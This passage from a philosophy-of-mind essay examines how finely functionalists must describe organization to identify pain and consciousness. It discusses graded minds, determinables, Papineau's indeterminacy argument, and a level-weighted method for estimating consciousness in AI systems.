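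A functionalist can reply that she means to preserve all of pain's many effects. But she then needs a grouping fine enough to preserve every effect on her list, and a longer list generally needs a finer grouping. If the list includes the exact time of each muscle twitch, she must include the precise timing of neural firing. If it includes how warm the person's head gets, she must include metabolism. If it includes every effect, then every physical difference counts, and she is back to the description that the collapse argument began with.

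Yablo gives a reason not to expect one grain to beat all the others. His principle compares a cause only with its own parts and with the states it is part of. He considers a stricter rule, which requires a cause to screen off every rival and be screened off by none. Suppose each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other, independently of the rest. The rule then has a 56 percent chance of eliminating both candidates if there are two, and a 98 percent chance of eliminating all of them if there are five. Yablo says the assumption about the odds is crude, but it shows how demanding the rule is, and he concludes that we shouldn't impose it on causes. A functionalist who wants a single correct grain for the whole mind seems to need something nearly as strict.

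It would be circular for a functionalist to choose experience as the effect and keep only the details that make a difference to what a person feels. On her view, a pain is the functional state itself, not an effect of it, so asking which details make a difference to the pain is asking which details belong in its definition. A dualist who thinks that brain states cause experiences can sensibly use this test, even if it is hard to carry out.

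She can still use the effects *of* experience, such as reports, memories and choices. Experimenters do this when they study which brain changes alter what people say they feel. Whether a given detail is conditionally irrelevant to one of these effects is then an empirical question, and the studies of lobsters and flies show how one might answer it. She can't learn from the experiments how much weight to give a person's report when it conflicts with his behavior, or whether an animal that can't report anything needs to match us in the states that produce our reports.

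## Doing without a single correct grain

Each proposed stopping point has depended on an earlier choice, such as how finely to describe behavior or which of pain's effects to count. A functionalist might conclude that no single grain is correct. Having a mind might come in degrees, or settling that someone is in pain might take less detail than settling exactly how the pain feels. The word "pain" might also be too imprecise to pick out one grain. A more cautious functionalist might think that one grain is correct but that nobody yet knows which.

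### Minds by degrees

Godfrey-Smith denies that a replacement part could exactly duplicate what a neuron does. He also holds that if the process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer in one system than in another, the experiences differ too, but only slightly. A functionalist can generalize this and say that a system's mental life resembles ours to the extent that its organization does.

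She still has to say how much each difference counts. Suppose we score each parity detector's similarity to the transistor version by giving it points for every description the two share. If "odd or even", "three switches with a majority vote" and the description of the electrons are worth a third each, the one-switch detector scores 1/3 and the relay version scores 2/3. If "odd or even" is worth 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, they score 0.8 and 0.9. Giving all the points to one description amounts to choosing a single grain. So the graded view replaces the choice of a grain with a choice of weights, and there are many more possible weightings than grains.

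On almost any weighting, the population of China gets a positive score when it runs a person's machine table, and a higher one when each citizen simulates a neuron. A brain made of chips scores at least as high as the neuron-simulating population, and higher if speed counts. But a thermostat also has an input, an output and an internal state, so it gets a few points too. The functionalist could set a minimum score for having a mind at all, but she would need a reason to choose that minimum over another, just as she needed a reason to choose one grain over another.

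It is also unclear what a low score means. It might mean that the population has an experience only slightly like pain, or that it is a borderline case of having experiences. It can't simply mean that the population feels a faint pain, because someone with a faint toothache is definitely having an experience. Similar organization guarantees neither an experience slightly like pain nor a borderline case of experience. An arch without its keystone falls down, and experience might likewise require a certain organization and be completely absent from systems that almost have it.

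Birch, in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (2022), argues that materialists should give up the "intuition of sharpness", the common view that experience must always be definitely present or definitely absent. Scientific theories of consciousness usually tie it to something that evolved gradually. If it requires a layered cortex, for example, there were probably once animals whose cortex was neither clearly layered nor clearly not. This seems right for anyone who identifies consciousness with a biological or functional property of that sort. But the argument supports only the existence of borderline cases between clear ones, not the claim that everything with some functional similarity to us is conscious to some degree. Birch expects few living species to be borderline.

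On the graded view, the collapse is a matter of degree. The more weight a functionalist gives to neural and chemical detail, the closer her scores come to the identity theorist's verdicts, but there is no particular weighting at which one theory turns into the other. If she gives all the weight to the complete physical description, her standard becomes stricter than the identity theorist's, because even you a moment from now would score zero compared with you now.

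### Being in pain and feeling exactly this

Anything scarlet is red, and anything red must be some particular shade, such as scarlet or crimson. Philosophers call red a *determinable* and its shades *determinates*. In *Theories of Consciousness*, David Papineau describes being conscious as a determinable whose determinates include being in pain and tasting chocolate. Pain has its own determinates, such as stabbing and throbbing pain, and each of these has narrower ones, down to exactly how a particular headache feels at a given moment.

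A functionalist can assign these states different grains. She might say that a coarse organization is enough for being in pain, and that the exact feel of a headache depends on much finer detail. If she uses your complete neural organization to define only the exact feel of your pain, other people can be in pain without feeling quite what you feel. A Martian whose memory works differently from ours could also be in pain, perhaps with a feel that no human pain has.

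The relation between determinables and determinates limits the grains she can choose. Since everything scarlet is red, whatever settles that a thing is scarlet also settles that it is red. Likewise, the grain that settles exactly how a pain feels must be fine enough to settle that it is a pain and an experience. So the grain can't get coarser as the states get more specific.

But the most general state could also require fine detail. If Block is right that experience may depend on how neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones, a system without this process might have no experience of any kind. Determinables allow a coarse grain for being in pain but give us no reason to adopt one. They also don't help with the population of China, because Block doubted whether it feels anything at all.

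In *Reduce Them All*, Pober (2022) gives a functionalist theory with several grains, which he calls resolutions. His example is a "word projector", anything that produces words for people to take in. At a low resolution, this category includes ink on paper, vocal cords and computer screens. A higher resolution separates visible words from audible ones, and a still higher one separates digital displays from handwriting. Pober thinks the broad and narrow categories can all be genuine kinds, because a kind needs only a cluster of properties that reliably occur together. He can therefore say what human pain and dog pain have in common, which Kim's list of local identities left out.

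Pober also argues that at a high enough resolution, a functional kind is identical to a physical kind. Suppose two systems fit the same functional description but differ physically. If the difference affects how they perform the function, we can make the description more detailed until it distinguishes them. If the difference doesn't affect this, he says, they belong to one broader physical kind, as steel and aluminum corkscrews are both metal.

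On this view, functionalism at high resolution is an identity theory, but it doesn't identify the mind with the brain. Pober says the physical kinds involved are not neural, since a being without carbon-based neurons could have a mind that works just like ours. His argument depends on a broad notion of a physical kind. He counts pixels of ink and pixels of light as the same type of physical thing because we can define both by location. If sharing such a definition is enough, relays and transistors arranged in the same way may also belong to one physical kind, and a functionalist gives up very little by accepting the identity.

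### Whether the word "pain" picks out one grain

In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau argues that our concepts of experiences leave the grain undecided. To find out what pain is, scientists look for a material property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they say they aren't. Suppose they find a physical property *P* that fits. Any brain with *P* also has a certain causal organization, *S*, which will normally fit the reports equally well. There will be many structural properties like *S*, because we can describe people in physiological, neural or computational terms.

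Testing a "silicon doppelganger" with *S* but not *P* wouldn't show whether it feels pain, because its organization guarantees that it will say "I am in pain" when someone pricks it, whether or not it feels anything. Papineau thinks a similar problem could arise among humans. If men's and women's brains carried out the same computations for pain using different arrangements of neurons, women could trust other women's reports of pain, but they couldn't rule out that men were using the word for a different experience.

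Human reports exclude some grains. Neural activity that occurs only in stabbing pains is too specific to be pain, and activity that also occurs in painless sensations of heat is too general. The grain that the collapse argument relies on is also too specific, because a complete physical state never recurs and so is absent from almost every pain that people report. If Papineau is right, it is indeterminate which of the grains that fit all human pains is the correct one.

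Papineau thinks there is no fact about whether the doppelganger is in pain, rather than a fact that scientists can't discover. He borrows an example from Block about an Arctic people with a word for whale oil, to whom traders bring a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. Their earlier use of the word may not have settled whether it applied to anything with that look and use, or only to oil from whales. The word could stand for either of two different kinds of property, whereas ordinary vagueness about baldness concerns where to draw a line on one scale.

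He argues that the question has no answer, not just that we can't find it. His argument relies on a theory of *phenomenal concepts*, the concepts we use when we think about an experience by having it or imagining it. He holds that these concepts refer to whatever they track, and that they track human experiences. Since *P* and *S* sort human experiences in the same way, nothing makes such a concept refer to one rather than the other. A functionalist like Lewis can reject this theory and say that "pain" means a causal role. This gives the functionalist a reason to prefer *S*, but she still has to decide how many of the platitudes about pain must be true of a state for the state to count as pain.

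Peter Carruthers's version of the argument is directly about grain. According to Birch, Carruthers compares having a global workspace, a system that makes information available throughout the mind, with having one built to the specific human plan. In humans the two always occur together. Nicholas Shea suggests that a concept refers to the property that explains why our predictions using the concept succeed. For example, we successfully predict that people will remember what they saw consciously better than what they saw unconsciously. Birch thinks Shea's proposal might favor a functional property with just enough detail to explain why such predictions succeed.

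However, Birch doubts that it could decide between a function and the neurons that perform it, because each explains the predictions at its own level. Predictions about insects or robots might distinguish the two, but we can't tell whether those predictions succeed without already knowing which property consciousness is. The same doubt seems to apply to deciding between two functional grains. The human plan is how humans realize a global workspace, and it may explain human memory just as well as the more general description does.

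José Luis Bermúdez objected that Papineau contradicts himself. If pain is identical to a material property, it seems that some particular property must definitely be pain. Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, replies with the example of a brewery whose new owner moves production elsewhere. It may be indeterminate whether the new beer is still "Jones's beer", though people who used the name before the move said something perfectly true. Mole suggests counting a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "Pain is a material property" is then true, while "pain is *P*" and "pain is *S*" are neither true nor false. This makes Papineau's position consistent, but it gives no reason to think that *P* and *S* are both acceptable ways of making "pain" precise.

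If Papineau is right, the dispute between functionalists and identity theorists is partly about how to use the word "pain", and they could settle it by convention. This avoids the collapse more completely than the graded view does. Neither theory turns into the other, because "pain is *S*" and "pain is *P*" are two ways of making the same word more precise.

A convention does not seem able to settle whether the doppelganger suffers. If a surgeon had to decide whether to give it an anesthetic, a ruling that the word "pain" applies only to creatures with *P* would not be a good reason to withhold one. Papineau answers that the doppelganger definitely feels as it does, and that only our description of it is vague. He thinks we sense a further question because we imagine pain as something beyond *P* and *S*.

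This answer is fairly convincing for pain, since the doppelganger might have an unfamiliar experience that is only somewhat like pain. It is less convincing about whether the doppelganger has any experience at all. Papineau says that consciousness in general is vague too, and that the phrase "like something to be" draws no sharp line among cats, slugs, plants and stones. But if so, "it definitely feels as it does" seems to mean only that it definitely is as it is, which is also true of a stone. The surgeon still has to decide whether to care about creatures with *S* or only those with *P*, and she can't settle that by noting that the word is vague.

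### Uncertainty about a definite grain

A functionalist who finds indeterminacy hard to accept can say that one grain is correct and divide her confidence among the candidates. Chandaria and colleagues offer a method for doing this in their September 2026 report on assessing consciousness in AI systems. Their critical level is the coarsest one that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. They acknowledge that a single critical level is an idealization, since a theory may have requirements at several levels. In such cases they use the finest grain that any part of the theory requires.

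They distinguish five levels of description:

- behavioral: the system's inputs and outputs
- computational: the algorithms that connect them
- intrinsic causal structure: how the system's physical parts constrain one another
- organismic: the functions of a living organism
- organism-environment: how the organism interacts with its surroundings

A level has to pass two tests to be on the list. Some serious theory must hold that consciousness depends on organization at that level, and the next coarser level must be unable to express the properties the theory appeals to. Chandaria and colleagues say that further levels could pass and that they aren't claiming nature comes in five layers. The tests are a sensible way to organize a debate, but they select levels because theorists disagree about them. A level could pass both tests even if the theory behind it were false, so passing isn't evidence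 that the level is the critical one. The report doesn't identify the correct level.

For each level, Chandaria and colleagues estimate how likely a system is to be conscious if that level is the critical one. They then average the estimates, weighted by how likely each level is to be critical. In an invented example, a system gets 0.9 at the two coarsest levels and 0.05 at the other three. The average is 0.39 with equal weights, about 0.82 if the two coarsest levels share 90 percent of the weight, and about 0.14 if the other three do, even though the evidence about the system is the same in each case.

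In Chandaria and colleagues' examples, a human scores 1.00 and a thermostat 0.00 under any weighting. A fly scores highly because the evidence for it is concentrated at the fine levels. For current language models, they compare an optimist's and a skeptic's reading of the same public evidence. With equal weights, the two results differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Moving weight between the coarse and fine levels changes the optimist's result by a factor of nearly ten. The assessments of language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. These are not measured probabilities, because Chandaria and colleagues stipulated the readings and the weights. They did so to show how much the result depends on them, and they warn against treating the range as established.

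Whether a finding is evidence for consciousness can depend on the level at which a theory describes the system. Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models keep a small set of internal representations that many later computations use, somewhat like a global workspace. But during each step information passes through the network in one direction, so later parts don't act back on earlier ones. The finding is some evidence for consciousness at the computational level, but Chandaria and colleagues say it makes no difference at the level of causal structure, because theories at that level require physical parts to constrain one another.

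These weights measure someone's confidence in each theory, whereas those in the graded view measure how much each kind of similarity contributes to having a mind. An assessment of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that a system is partly conscious. A person who gives the population of China a 40 percent chance of feeling pain can still think that it either definitely feels pain or definitely doesn't. Her uncertainty doesn't affect the collapse argument either, because if one grain is correct, whether other things could share our organization at that grain doesn't depend on whether we know which grain it is.

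This method is incompatible with Papineau's view. If nothing settles which grain "conscious" refers to, it makes no sense to give the computational level a 20 percent chance of being the right one, just as it would make no sense to give those odds to the word for whale oil having always covered petroleum. Chandaria and colleagues assume, without claiming to have established it, that there is a discoverable connection between a system's organization and its experience. But even if the connection exists, Papineau's doppelganger casts doubt on whether it is discoverable, because two levels that always occur together in humans will fit every human report equally well.
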